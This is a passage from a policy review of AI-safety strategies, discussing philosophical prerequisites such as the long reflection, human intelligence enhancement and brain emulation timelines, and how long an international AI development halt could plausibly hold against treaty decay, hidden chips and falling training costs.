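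Experiments help theorists in return. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes ARC's earlier experiments on rare behaviours, in which methods that used a network's internal workings beat simple sampling. The team then moved to simpler networks and arrived at the matching sampling principle. So a developer that aligns AI by experiment could gain from theory within a year or two, even if theorists never complete the full theory. Under a complete halt, theorists would gain time but lose access to new systems that might have exposed errors in their ideas.

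### Why ethics might have to come first

Proving that an AI does what people intend doesn't settle what they should intend. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), the computer scientist Wei Dai argues that a good long-term future depends on correctly answering many philosophical questions that humans find very hard. For example, people may soon have to decide whether digital minds can suffer. If people wrongly decide that they can't, a perfectly obedient AI might create billions of miserable digital workers because its users asked for cheap labour.

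Dai lists five ways in which AI could still go right:

- People solve the important philosophical problems in advance and build the answers into the AI.
- They solve metaphilosophy, meaning that they come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as mathematical reasoning, and build that into the AI so that it can find the answers.
- The AI learns to reason about philosophy from humans, or from simulations of them.
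- Humanity stops technological progress some time after AI arrives but before it settles space, and spends thousands or millions of years on the questions.
- AI systems stay corrigible, which means that their users can correct them. Some users care about philosophy, and their AIs protect them and their share of resources until they have found the answers.

Dai finds it hard to see humanity reaching any of these without something going wrong, given competition, the difficulty of coordination and the ways human judgement can fail. One reader called this an argument from lack of imagination. Dai answered that he had listed only the ways he and others had thought of, and that not finding an easy one after years is some evidence that the problem is hard.

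Another reader suggested that humanity might need few answers for a pretty good future, even if the best possible one required nearly all of them. Dai accepted a significant chance of this but didn't want to rely on it. Someone content with a world of healthy, free and happy people has much less reason to wait than someone who wants to avoid losing most of what the universe could contain.

### The long reflection

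Dai's fourth way is now known as the long reflection. He credits the philosopher William MacAskill with the idea of a period lasting thousands or millions of years, though he isn't sure who first suggested it. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord made it the second of three stages. Humanity first makes itself safe from extinction, then thinks carefully about what future it wants, and only then sets out to achieve it.

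Dai thinks it fairly likely that the work would take at least a hundred years, which he considers not very different in practice from thousands. He supports the idea, whereas the estimate of "decades" for mathematical theory comes from its critics. Nobody knows how to calculate the time required. Philosophers have argued about some of these questions for over two thousand years and have no agreed test for when they have finished.

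No other route needs agreement that lasts so long. A single country or company that began to settle space, or built a superintelligence to enforce its own values, could end the reflection for everyone. The agreement would also have to outlast the people who made it. If its risk of collapse were the same every year, that risk would have to be below about 7% for the agreement to have a 50% chance of surviving ten years. The limit would be about 0.7% for a century and 0.07% for a thousand years.

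Aligned AI systems might bring the risk that low by detecting and stopping anyone who broke the rules. In Dai's version, these systems would already exist, because progress stops only after AI arrives. The reflection would therefore not lengthen the delay needed before superintelligence, but humanity would have to agree on who controlled the systems. Getting the answers before superintelligence, as in Dai's first two ways, would require a halt of perhaps a century without such help.

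Reflection also might not lead to a single answer. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has pointed out that what a person would value after much thought depends on the process of reflection, and that somebody has to choose which process to trust. If so, the rules of a long reflection would partly determine its result, and countries might disagree about the rules as strongly as they do about values.

### Leaving the moral questions until later

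The usual reply is that humanity needs only safe, correctable ("corrigible") AI at first, and that people can then use it to think about ethics with more help and less danger than they have today. A researcher who summarised Dai's argument for a newsletter was most optimistic about this approach, the fifth that Dai describes. He suggested that a corrigible AI could even help solve metaphilosophy, and that any method people could use now should be easier with its help.

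Dai worried that an AI people consult all the time might change their values by accident, even through the questions it asks, and that other people could use AI to change them on purpose. Dai also worried that if AI systems obey their users, competition will push companies to satisfy careless users too, and that if the systems obey the companies instead, the companies will have enormous power, which may corrupt them. The researcher replied that people can corrupt one another's values without AI, and that a careful overseer could tell the AI to hold back risky questions until it understood the danger.

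The main disagreement between Dai and the researcher seemed to be whether AI would be worse at philosophy than at technology. Dai expects companies to spend far more on technical ability because customers pay for it, so new powers would arrive faster than the wisdom to use them. The researcher thought AI might narrow the gap, since humans are only just capable of philosophy, which leaves more room for improvement. Neither had strong evidence, though Dai's view gets some support from the fact that companies can measure whether code works much more easily than whether a moral argument is sound.

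MacAskill has also come to doubt that every decision can wait. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while human thought and institutions sped up much less. It compares this to living through the last century of technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Aligned superintelligence could help with many of the resulting decisions, but some would have to be made before it existed. For instance, an agreement to share power may be possible only while nobody knows who will hold it.

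Leaving ethics until later works for moral questions that stay open. People can postpone a theory of what makes a life go well if they will still have the power to act on the answer. They can't postpone the decision about who controls the first superintelligence, or undo a claim to distant resources once its owner can defend it. This approach doesn't require a century-long halt before superintelligence, but it does require the US and China, and eventually nearly all states, to put off irreversible steps once they have it.

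## Enhancing humans and emulating brains

Yudkowsky and Soares propose making people smarter before anyone attempts alignment. Parents could choose genes that make their children more intelligent, doctors might learn to improve adult brains, or scientists could copy human minds into computers. All of this would take decades, so Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to shut down frontier AI development first.

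### Why start with people

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that alignment doesn't look impossible to them, but they worry that researchers can't tell a real solution from an attractive mistake. Alchemists similarly convinced themselves that they could turn lead into gold, and only repeated failure could show them they were wrong. A chemist can usually survive such failures, but the first serious failure with superintelligence might kill everyone.

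People slightly more capable than Einstein might succeed with far fewer failures. Einstein worked out general relativity from a few hints, long before anyone could check it against clocks on satellites. Yudkowsky and Soares think people a step or two beyond him would notice when they were fooling themselves, and would still make mistakes but no longer be systematically overconfident. Einstein is an awkward example, though, because he spent his last decades on a unified theory of physics that never worked.

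The experimental route would give this job to AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve a problem that the best human researchers can't is probably already dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. Enhanced people would have the same kind of brain and the same basic emotions as everyone else. They would also only have to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence, a much smaller task than becoming one.

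Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on alignment for years before he turned to reprogenetics, makes a similar argument in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). He wants many people whose abilities are seven standard deviations above average. One standard deviation is 15 IQ points, so this is nominally an IQ of 205. Only about one person in a trillion would be that far above average, so there has probably never been one. IQ is a rough measure even for ordinary people, and Benson-Tilsen uses it mainly because researchers can measure it. He also wants wisdom, creativity and good judgement, which are harder to measure and so harder to increase.

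Yudkowsky and Soares say the enhancement plan can't run alongside AI development, because a large number of enhanced researchers would need years or decades to work on alignment and would lose a race against AI companies that might finish in six years. They consider enhancement the most promising use of a shutdown that they know of, but they want people to pursue other ideas too.

### Reprogenetics, step by step

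Reprogenetics begins with data about people who are already alive. Researchers compare the genes and test results of very many people, then add up the small effects of many genetic variants into a polygenic score, which predicts part of a trait. According to Benson-Tilsen, such scores explained a little over 12% of the differences in IQ between people in 2024. He rounds this down to a ninth. The correlation between score and IQ is the square root of that share, so

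expected gain = √(share of differences explained) × strength of selection

Selection that raises the score by ten standard deviations gives a gain of √(1/9) × 10, or about 3.3 standard deviations (50 IQ points).

Picking the best of a dozen ordinary embryos falls far short of ten standard deviations, so laboratories would have to select repeatedly. In iterated meiotic selection, cells in a dish undergo meiosis, the kind of division that produces eggs and sperm and reshuffles genes. Researchers keep the cells with the best scores, combine them in pairs and repeat. Benson-Tilsen estimates that this would take a few months and cost very roughly $100,000 once somebody can make cultured cells undergo meiosis. Laboratories could also assemble the best chromosomes from several cells, or edit individual gene variants with CRISPR.

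The selected cell then has to become a healthy egg, sperm or embryo, and Benson-Tilsen sees this step as the main bottleneck. Cells carry chemical marks on their DNA that affect which genes they use, and an embryo can develop properly only if it starts with the right marks. Scientists don't fully know which marks these are or how to put them on a cell grown from a stem cell. Once the egg, sperm or embryo was ready, doctors would use in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which has already produced millions of babies, and the child would then have to grow up.

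A gain of 50 points would be extraordinary for a family but is well short of Benson-Tilsen's target. The average child would have an IQ of about 150, and many people like that are alive today. If everything the score doesn't capture varied among these children as it does now, about one in 20,000 would be seven standard deviations above average, so producing a thousand of them would take 20 million births. If the average gain were six standard deviations, roughly one in seven would be that far above average. The plan therefore depends heavily on better scores or stronger selection. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*, an advocate of reprogenetics called a gain of two standard deviations very likely and a gain of three to six or more fairly likely, even in the first generation. The advocate's main doubt was whether the benefits of so many variants would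 keep adding up. Nobody can settle that by studying existing people, because none of them has nearly that many favourable variants.

### How long reprogenetics would take

Estimates of how long it will take to get the technology working vary a lot. The founder of a gene-editing company has guessed five to eight years. Another researcher, in the discussion of *AI 2040*, thought success quite likely within a couple of decades. More money could clearly shorten this stage. The founder complained that one promising project couldn't raise $4 million for tests in primates.

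Enhanced children would still have to grow up before they could do research. A gifted teenager might contribute at 15, but a commenter on Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* (2026) points out that an enhanced child would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years. After those 15 to 25 years, the enhanced researchers would still have to solve alignment, for which Yudkowsky and Soares allow "years or decades". The 5 and 20 years used for that stage in the schedule below are guesses.

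| Stage | If all goes well | If it goes slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Making the technology work | 5 years | 20 years |
| Selecting cells, IVF and pregnancy | 1 year | 1 year |
| Growing up and training | 15 years | 25 years |
| Solving alignment | 5 years | 20 years |
| Total | 26 years | 66 years |
| Finishing year, starting in 2026 | 2052 | 2092 |

Even if a clinic could start tomorrow, the first column would shrink only to 21 years.

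Benson-Tilsen concedes that reprogenetics is almost useless if powerful AI arrives within 15 years, but he thinks people are too confident that it will. In his view, today's systems are skilful mainly where they could copy large amounts of human work, and they show little sign of the flexible intelligence that produced that work. He also expects AI to speed up the most important research only a little, because writing code isn't what holds that research back. METR's findings at Anthropic count against this, since METR attributed most of a large speed-up in AI progress to AI's own contribution. Benson-Tilsen also argues that if nobody works on a lasting solution while AI development is paused, the danger will be the same when the pause ends, so he would rather start now than regret the delay in ten years.

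### Enhancing adults

Benson-Tilsen expects methods for improving adults to also take decades without a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, even though adults have already grown up. If somebody set up such a project, he would switch to adult methods.

Much of the difficulty is a lack of data. Geneticists can learn from billions of living people, each with a different combination of genes, while someone who tries a new treatment on an adult brain may wait a year to learn about a single person. Animals are little help except for testing safety, because nobody has a measure of animal intelligence that carries over to humans. Volunteers also get better at intelligence tests with practice, and an effective treatment might take years to show results, since people would have to develop new ways of thinking to benefit from it. An adult programme would therefore need many slow experiments,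 one after another.

Adult brains are also harder to change. They have lost many of their long-range connections, and others have become fixed. Growing brains can compensate for small disturbances in ways adult brains can't. The skull and the blood-brain barrier make it harder to deliver drugs, cells and electrodes. There is also less money in enhancing adults, because it has no market comparable to parents who want healthy children. The techniques for avoiding genetic disease in children are nearly the same as those for raising their intelligence.

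Benson-Tilsen's overview gives two or three standard deviations as an optimistic ceiling on the intelligence gain from gene editing in adults, because many of the relevant genes act in childhood and the edits would reach only some of the brain's cells. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one of the people behind a well-known proposal for such editing said that it had been far too optimistic and needed major breakthroughs in making the edits and delivering them to the brain. He still thought the goal was worth pursuing, and was starting an organisation that would spend a year mapping out the options. Other candidates include transplanting at least 100 million laboratory-grown neurons and using signalling molecules to restore a childlike ability to learn, neither of which is close to being demonstrated.

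### Brain implants and merging with machines

A brain-computer interface reads signals from neurons, and may also send signals back, usually through electrodes in the brain. Some people hope such devices will let humans merge with AI, so that people can do anything AI can.

Devices in 2026 are far from this. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that current electrode arrays can usually record up to about 1,000 neurons at a time. Neuralink, the best-known company in the field, uses 64 thin threads of electrodes. Inserting the threads damages tissue, and it can be hard to tell which neuron produced which signal. Benson-Tilsen estimated in 2024 that implants provided fewer than 10,000 connections, while a large effect on problem-solving would probably need more than a million. He added that electrodes killed more neurons than they recorded, which would rule out simply adding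 more of them.

The necessary improvement is therefore at least a hundredfold. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of a longer report, estimates that scientists' ability to collect brain data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that pace, a hundredfold increase would take about 29 years. Implants might improve faster than laboratory instruments because companies hope to sell them, but implants also have to be safe enough to leave in a person's head.

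More connections would not be enough, because someone also has to decide what to connect the brain to. Benson-Tilsen argues that programmers don't know how to write software that helps with creative or philosophical thinking. He has more hope for linking distant parts of one brain, or two people's brains, since neurons can already work with other neurons. When a reader of *AI 2040* suggested that implants could add three or four standard deviations, Kokotajlo replied that he didn't expect this and would have written a different scenario if he had.

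A further problem is that merging with a capable AI doesn't replace the work of aligning it. If the chip does most of the useful thinking, it is itself a powerful AI that somebody has to align before connecting it to anyone. If the brain does most of the thinking instead, the merged person can't keep up with an AI that runs without a brain. Merging might still make life with aligned AI better.

### How to emulate a brain

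Whole brain emulation would copy an adult, so there would be no wait for a child to grow up. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation, which reproduces the causes of behaviour inside the brain, from simulation. A simulation, such as a language model trained on someone's diary, might imitate the writer well, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out. An emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none.

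To emulate a brain, scientists have to be able to record what neurons do in a living brain, using electrodes or proteins that glow when a cell is active. After death, they have to map the wiring by cutting the brain into extremely thin slices, photographing each slice and tracing every neuron from one to the next. They then have to build a computer model with that wiring and adjust it until its activity matches the recordings.

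Recording brain activity is furthest behind. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has simultaneously captured the individual signals of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. Researchers can watch nearly the whole brain of a young zebrafish, but the usual method is too slow to pick out single signals. Even the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, is difficult to record because it moves its head quickly. According to Schons, the best recordings cover about half of its neurons for a few minutes, and only while the worm is held still.

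Researchers have made more progress on wiring maps. The first, of *C. elegans* in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron. According to the report's summary, a complete map becomes a realistic project at $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human. A mouse brain has 70 million neurons and a human brain has 86 billion, so those prices are about $14 and $1.16 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, a human map would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than a fly's.

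The summary projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030. That would be much faster than the average pace since 1986, at which another hundredfold fall would take about 35 years. The projection depends mainly on reducing proofreading, in which people correct the output of software that traces neurons. This can take 40 hours or more for a single mouse neuron. A Google tool has cut this work about 80-fold, and the research organisation E11 Bio labels neurons with combinations of proteins so that software can tell them apart more easily. Schons therefore thinks a first mouse map could cost as little as $100 million and take about five years.

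Human-scale brain models already exist, but only in a limited sense. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. They guessed most of the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron a fifth to a tenth of its real number of connections. The model ran at 1/120 of normal speed. Another group used the real wiring of a fruit fly's 140,000 neurons and reproduced how it responds to sugar and feeds, but they had to silence most of the virtual brain to do it.

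Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably fewer than 5,000 including neighbouring fields. More money could therefore make a large difference, though a field this small would need years to train enough people to spend it well.

### When emulation might arrive, and whether it would help

Schons, who led the report, expects a good emulation of a fruit fly or a young fish in three to eight years, for around $100 million. If that works, a mouse might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these dates optimistic. The human date could be 20 to 50 years too early, and the costs could be ten times as high.

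His dates are also for emulating a generic human brain. Scientists would have to combine data from many individuals, so the first emulations would not have any particular person's memories or character. Making a thousand copies of a trusted alignment researcher would require much more.

In a 2026 memo, one analyst doubts that emulation will matter for the arrival of powerful AI. The analyst's earliest date for emulation is the mid-2040s, but this relies heavily on Schons and his colleagues, so it doesn't count as independent support. The memo's argument about learning is more original. Scientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds over milliseconds or seconds. They know much less about how its connections change over hours and days, because the methods that show those connections in enough detail destroy the brain. Most plans for emulation leave these changes out. A model built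 that way might behave plausibly for some minutes, but it could not form new memories, so it would be no use as a researcher.

Small errors in the rules of learning might also change who the person is. Sleep loss, antidepressants and small genetic differences all affect people's thinking, and the analyst suggests that an inaccurate emulation might be in effect drunk or insane. Such a mind could be less trustworthy than a well-tested AI, even though the original person was trustworthy.

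The analyst estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 of the AI chips common in the mid-2020s, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run, and work at no more than about five times human speed. An hour of its work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a well-paid expert's work. Chips will get cheaper, and somebody might find a way to compress the model, but AI built for the same work would also benefit from cheaper chips.

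The analyst gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety in principle, and then a 10% chance that politics would allow a long enough halt, for a combined chance of 1%. People who back this route already assume a halt, so only the first estimate matters to them. That estimate is still low, and it is one person's guess.

Benson-Tilsen instead objects that a partly successful emulation would not have the natural limits of a brain inside a skull, and might teach AI developers how to build something much more capable. He also fears that scientists would copy the more uniform outer parts of the brain before the older, deeper parts that he thinks matter more for values. The result might think like a human but have different values. Schons himself first became interested in emulation as a way to make AI safer. He has become less sure about that because AI is moving so fast, and now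 puts more weight on emulation's value for medicine and basic science.

### Whether enhancement is what a long halt is for

A reader of *AI 2040* asked why Plan S, the scenario's full shutdown, never mentions enhancing people. The reader thought enhancement was the obvious use of the extra time, and that leaving it out made Plan S look weaker than it was.

In the AI Futures Project's discussion, Kokotajlo said that enhancement was one of several ways the world might become better prepared, along with better public debate, reliable lie detectors and rules that make developers prove their systems safe. But enhancement might also make things worse. "Superbabies" could race to build superintelligence and get there sooner because they were smarter. Brain implants might drive people slightly mad, and a million users of the unsafe versions might try to build superintelligence in their basements.

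The reader found Kokotajlo's alternatives much weaker than a general rise in intelligence. If everyone were three standard deviations less intelligent, the reader argued, humanity might build superintelligence without noticing the danger. A world three standard deviations more intelligent would probably have options that nobody can think of now. Some enhanced people might want to race, but most would want to stop them. Enhanced people might also find ways to prolong the halt, or decide to emulate a few wise people instead of building a superintelligence from scratch.

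Kokotajlo had imagined a small group of exceptional children, while the reader meant most of the population. He thought it almost impossible to raise the whole world by three standard deviations within 30 years, and still very unlikely within 60, even if a ban on AI development held for a century. Governments would have to impose the technology, or a practice that most people find abhorrent would have to become normal. Many parents would wait to see how the first enhanced children turned out as adults, so he put the minimum time at about 40 years. Even this may be too short, because if every child from 2046 onwards were enhanced, most people over 50 in 2096 still would not be.

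Public opinion supports his caution. Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* puts support for reprogenetics at very roughly 45% for preventing disease and 30% for raising intelligence. One commenter there objected that any such programme is too close to eugenics to discuss without doing harm. Another feared that if one country enhanced its children and its neighbour refused, the first would come to treat the second as inferior. Benson-Tilsen replies that parents must make the choice without pressure from the state, and that the technology should be cheap enough for everyone. He expects enhanced children to vary too much to form a separate group, which seems more plausible for a gain of one standard deviation than for seven.

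Yudkowsky and Soares's plan needs a large number of exceptional researchers rather than most of the population, so the 40 to 60 years don't apply to it. Kokotajlo's other worry applies most to those researchers. He pointed out that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI already have very high IQs. This may only show that AI companies hire clever people, not that cleverness makes people want to race. But the companies would try to hire enhanced researchers too, unless the halt had closed that kind of work to everyone.

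Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enhanced people might try to seize power. They would choose people who are visibly altruistic, raise their intelligence only slowly and put them in well-designed institutions. Selecting for altruism is easier with adults, who have a record anyone can examine, than with embryos. If embryos were enhanced, parents would have to raise many more children than the project needed, and somebody would later have to choose among them as adults. Benson-Tilsen thinks enhancement would probably lower the risk from AI but says he isn't sure.

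How desirable human enhancement is depends on why alignment is hard. If researchers have failed because so few people have tried, as one reader of MIRI's strategy update suspected, training more researchers is much quicker than raising a generation of enhanced people. If alignment is hard in the way a Moon landing would have been for the ancient Greeks, a comparison Benson-Tilsen likes, more researchers of the same ability may not be enough. But the people who eventually reached the Moon weren't noticeably more intelligent than the Greeks. They had two thousand more years of accumulated knowledge, and a halt to AI development might give researchers time to accumulate some of the knowledge they lack, with or without enhancement.

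### How many years of delay each method needs

The table combines these estimates, assuming that work starts in 2026 and that very capable AI doesn't help. For adult methods, it allows 10 to 30 years of research and two years for people to learn to use their new abilities. For emulation, it assumes that the first human model is ready between 2048 and 2098 and that the emulated researchers then work at five times human speed. As before, it assumes that solving alignment takes 5 to 20 years of work.

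| Method | Finishing year | Default date 2027 | Default date 2030 | Default date 2042 | Default date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprogenetics | 2052–2092 | 25–65 years | 22–62 years | 10–50 years | 2–42 years |
| Adult enhancement, including implants | 2043–2078 | 16–51 years | 13–48 years | 1–36 years | none to 28 years |
| Emulation | 2049–2102 | 22–75 years | 19–72 years | 7–60 years | none to 52 years |

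The row for adult enhancement looks best but is the least reliable, because nobody has yet found a method that they have strong reason to think would work in adults. The early date for emulation is nearly as doubtful, since it assumes that the first emulation of a human brain is good enough to do research. The estimate for reprogenetics is more reliable because most of its steps extend existing techniques, and the longest stage in the fast case is the children growing up.

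If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, these methods would require a halt of at least 13 years, and more likely several decades. Plan A provides only ten years. A single country could do the research and raise the children, but nearly every country would have to observe the halt.

The kind of halt also matters, because if governments destroyed most advanced chips and the factories that make them, geneticists could carry on much as before, but scientists working on emulation would lose the computers they need. A government that wants emulation would have to leave a good deal of computing power in the world, which would make the halt harder to police for as long as the work took. To an inspector, a building with 20,000 AI chips running a human mind would look much like a secret AI project.

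## How long a slowdown or halt could last

Reprogenetics and brain emulation would probably need a halt of several decades, and Plan A needs a ten-year slowdown. No government has tried either, so there is no direct evidence of how long one would last. People who debate the question look at old arms control treaties and estimate how many chips a cheating country could hide and how quickly AI is getting cheaper to train.

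Mowshowitz argues in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* that the deal helps only if alignment is hard enough that the world needs the deal, but easy enough that researchers can solve it before the deal unravels. The longer a route takes, the harder it is to meet the second condition.

### The strictest proposals

MIRI's Technical Governance Team has drafted a treaty for a worldwide halt led by the United States and China (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The two countries would be the first members of an executive council, which could later admit other states with a lot of influence over AI. The coalition would offer security and access to AI infrastructure to countries that joined, and could impose sanctions on those that refused.

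The team wants every country to take part because developers outside a smaller agreement would soon catch up. They estimate that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China stopped without restraining anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The treaty would limit the total number of calculations that developers use to train a model:

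| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the training |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The treaty's upper limit on training is low enough that it would ban training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could still use existing AI.

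The treaty would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 of them running continuously would reach the lower threshold in a week and the upper one in two years. The treaty would also ban research that moves AI towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect, since better algorithms would get more out of every permitted operation.

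As in the team's earlier plan, the halt would end only when researchers had made it safe to continue. Scher and colleagues believe their design would work technically if governments adopted it today, but they accept that the political will doesn't exist, that the US would give up its lead and that the treaty would create some risk of authoritarian abuse.

Plan S, the full shutdown in *AI 2040*, is less detailed, and Kokotajlo says he deliberately left its ending open. *Executive summary*, a blogger's guide to the scenario, quotes its authors' preferred version, in which companies stop making frontier AI more capable and resume after several years, once the world has planned a safe way forward. *AI 2040* says even a well-run Plan S would plausibly collapse within a decade or so. It recommends the plan to people who expect the agreement to be stable and doubt that training more capable systems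 early would help with safety.

A third proposal, "Plan A*", appeared in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario. It came from a staff member at Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, who had spent months helping with *AI 2040*. Governments would heavily restrict the supply of chips instead of building ever more data centres and trying to hold back algorithmic progress. Algorithms would still improve, but much more slowly. The proposer thinks this alone would often gain 15 to 30 years, but this is a guess with no published calculation behind it. *Additional research for Plan A*, a list of open questions from the scenario's authors, agrees that limits on chips would be easier to enforce than the limits in their own plan.

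### How long treaties have held

Alexander expects a long agreement to fail mainly because of the history of arms control. In *Introducing Plan A*, he treats START and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, as one arrangement that held for a few decades. START took effect in 1994 and expired in 2009. New START replaced it in 2011, Russia suspended its participation in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The US left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, less than two and a half years after it took effect in January 2016.

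Alexander chose treaties that ended, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970. Nearly every country still belongs to it, although North Korea left and built nuclear weapons. These treaties have therefore lasted from about two years to more than fifty.

None of these treaties closely resembles a halt on AI. Under START, both sides kept enough missiles to destroy each other, so minor cheating gained them little, whereas a country that secretly built superintelligence might gain power over everyone else. But governments that share Kokotajlo's fear of their own AI systems have a reason to keep an AI treaty that they did not have for missile treaties.

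The scenario's authors have put a number on the risk. In a reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, they give roughly a 50% chance that their deal would dissolve or become significantly weaker by 2040, about ten years after it began. If the risk is the same every year, and an agreement has an even chance of surviving *h* years, then

chance of surviving *t* years = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

The table applies this to three values of *h*: two years, based on the Iran deal; ten years, the authors' estimate; and about thirty years, based on the START treaties.

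| Delay needed | Even odds at 2 years | Even odds at 10 years | Even odds at 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 71% | 93% | 98% |
| 10 years | 3% | 50% | 79% |
| 26 years | under 1% | 16% | 55% |
| 50 years | under 1% | 3% | 31% |

If a route requires 26 years of delay, as the 30-year programme does with a default date of 2030, the delay has about a one in six chance of lasting that long even after governments sign, by the authors' estimate. Someone who expects an AI treaty to last as long as the START treaties would put the odds at slightly better than even. That difference is enough to make a person back Plan S instead of Plan A.

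The risk won't be constant. The Iran deal ended when a new American president rejected it, and 26 years would include six or seven presidential elections. An agreement that survived its first few changes of government might become routine, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty has for most of its members. But it might also get harder to keep as AI became cheaper to build.

The terms of a deal could also affect how long it lasts. Mowshowitz reports the view that China would accept equality with the US but would reject a deal that locked in American superiority. If Chinese leaders signed such a deal anyway, they would have a reason to leave it as soon as they could.

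The commenter who wants governments to destroy chip factories is much more hopeful about a long halt. He thinks a race would probably not restart for a very long time, because countries would have shown they were serious by blowing up their own equipment. He suggests that after a hundred years the great powers might be as friendly as France and Germany are now. His model is Europe's progress since 1926, though that period includes the Second World War.

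### Whether a country could cheat

Inspectors would have to check that known data centres were doing only what their owners declared, and that nobody was running large ones in secret. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds workable ways to check international AI agreements, but expects serious technical and political difficulties in some areas, particularly detailed rules for mobile AI-enabled devices such as weapons.

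The equipment for monitoring known data centres isn't ready. Alexander says it would take one to two years to develop technology that shows each country what the other's chips are doing. Until then, governments could use the cruder method in MIRI's draft and give inspectors constant physical access. Those who want the better technology would have to start funding it before anyone agrees to a treaty, because a default date of 2027 would leave no time to develop it afterwards.

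Secret data centres are the harder problem, but AI chips are easier to trace than most weapons materials. Few companies design them, few factories can make them, and large data centres use as much electricity as cities. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US and China could find 98.5% of existing chips by combining such clues with customer records.

The other 1.5% is a pessimistic figure. *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's analysis of a competent Chinese effort that starts hiding chips a year before the deal. The project gives an 80% chance that such an effort could secretly obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. According to a reader, the median estimate was equal to 1.5 million H100s.

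The authors say a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. If progress were proportional to computing power, the project would need 30 years to do what the leaders did in one. They expect it to go faster than that, because ideas spread even when chips don't, but still to need more than a decade. They give it around a 10% chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. The project would also struggle to use the legally permitted expert-level AIs for its research, because inspectors would be monitoring them.

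The estimate depends on how early the deal starts. In the scenario, the deal begins about a year before AI can fully automate coding. According to the paper, secret projects would be much more worrying if governments waited until AI was already speeding up its own development. If only three months of work at full speed remained instead of a year, a secret project that would have needed ten years might need two and a half. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that such a late start is no longer a remote possibility.

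How long a slowdown or halt could last also depends on how efficient algorithms can become. The same reader argues that a human brain needs about one petaFLOP, or 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 1.5 million H100s could run more than a million brains' worth of calculation. Nobody knows how to write software that efficient. The authors point out that people have tried to build brain-like AI for a long time without success. The reader's comparison shows that the hidden chips might be enough in principle, but gives no estimate of when they would be.

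Another reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog, thinks China would have a reason to cheat even if it expected its secret project to fail, because the deal would slow the US either way. If the US discovered the project, it might leave the deal, so even a failed project could end the agreement.

The worry about cheating has some historical basis. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and ran a huge secret weapons programme for about two decades afterwards. But that treaty had no inspections, and a biological laboratory is much easier to hide than a data centre.

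The commenter who would destroy the factories thinks there is a better than 70% chance that spies would find a secret AI project, and he expects other countries to bomb any project that was found. He also believes that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If so, a project that couldn't replace its chips would probably not last the decade it needed. Someone objected that fear of AI doesn't remove the temptation to cheat, because two frightened governments would agree on a lower limit, but each could still gain an advantage by secretly going a little above it.

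A cheat could also try to combine many ordinary computers. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, from Alexander's blog, explains that slow connections and limited memory make this very inefficient, and that the largest successful decentralised training run reached about 0.1% of frontier scale. If frontier models take about 10²⁶ operations, 0.1% is 10²³. That is far from superintelligence, but already above the level at which MIRI's draft would require approval.

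### Cheaper training

An agreement that limits training has to account for researchers continually finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations. CFG, a European think tank, estimates that this efficiency grows about threefold a year. Other estimates are as high as 60-fold a year for matching an existing model's capabilities. A commenter on *AI 2040* expects software to improve efficiency only 100- to 1,000-fold in a decade, or about 1.6- to 2-fold a year.

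If a training run takes *C* operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years

operations needed = *C* / *g*ᵗ

If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take about 1.7 × 10²¹ after ten years. That is below the lower threshold in MIRI's draft, so developers could train it without approval. The next table shows how long the compute needed for such a model would take to fall below each threshold.

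| Yearly gain | Below 10²⁴ (banned above this) | Below 10²² (monitored above this) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10 times | 2 years | 4 years |
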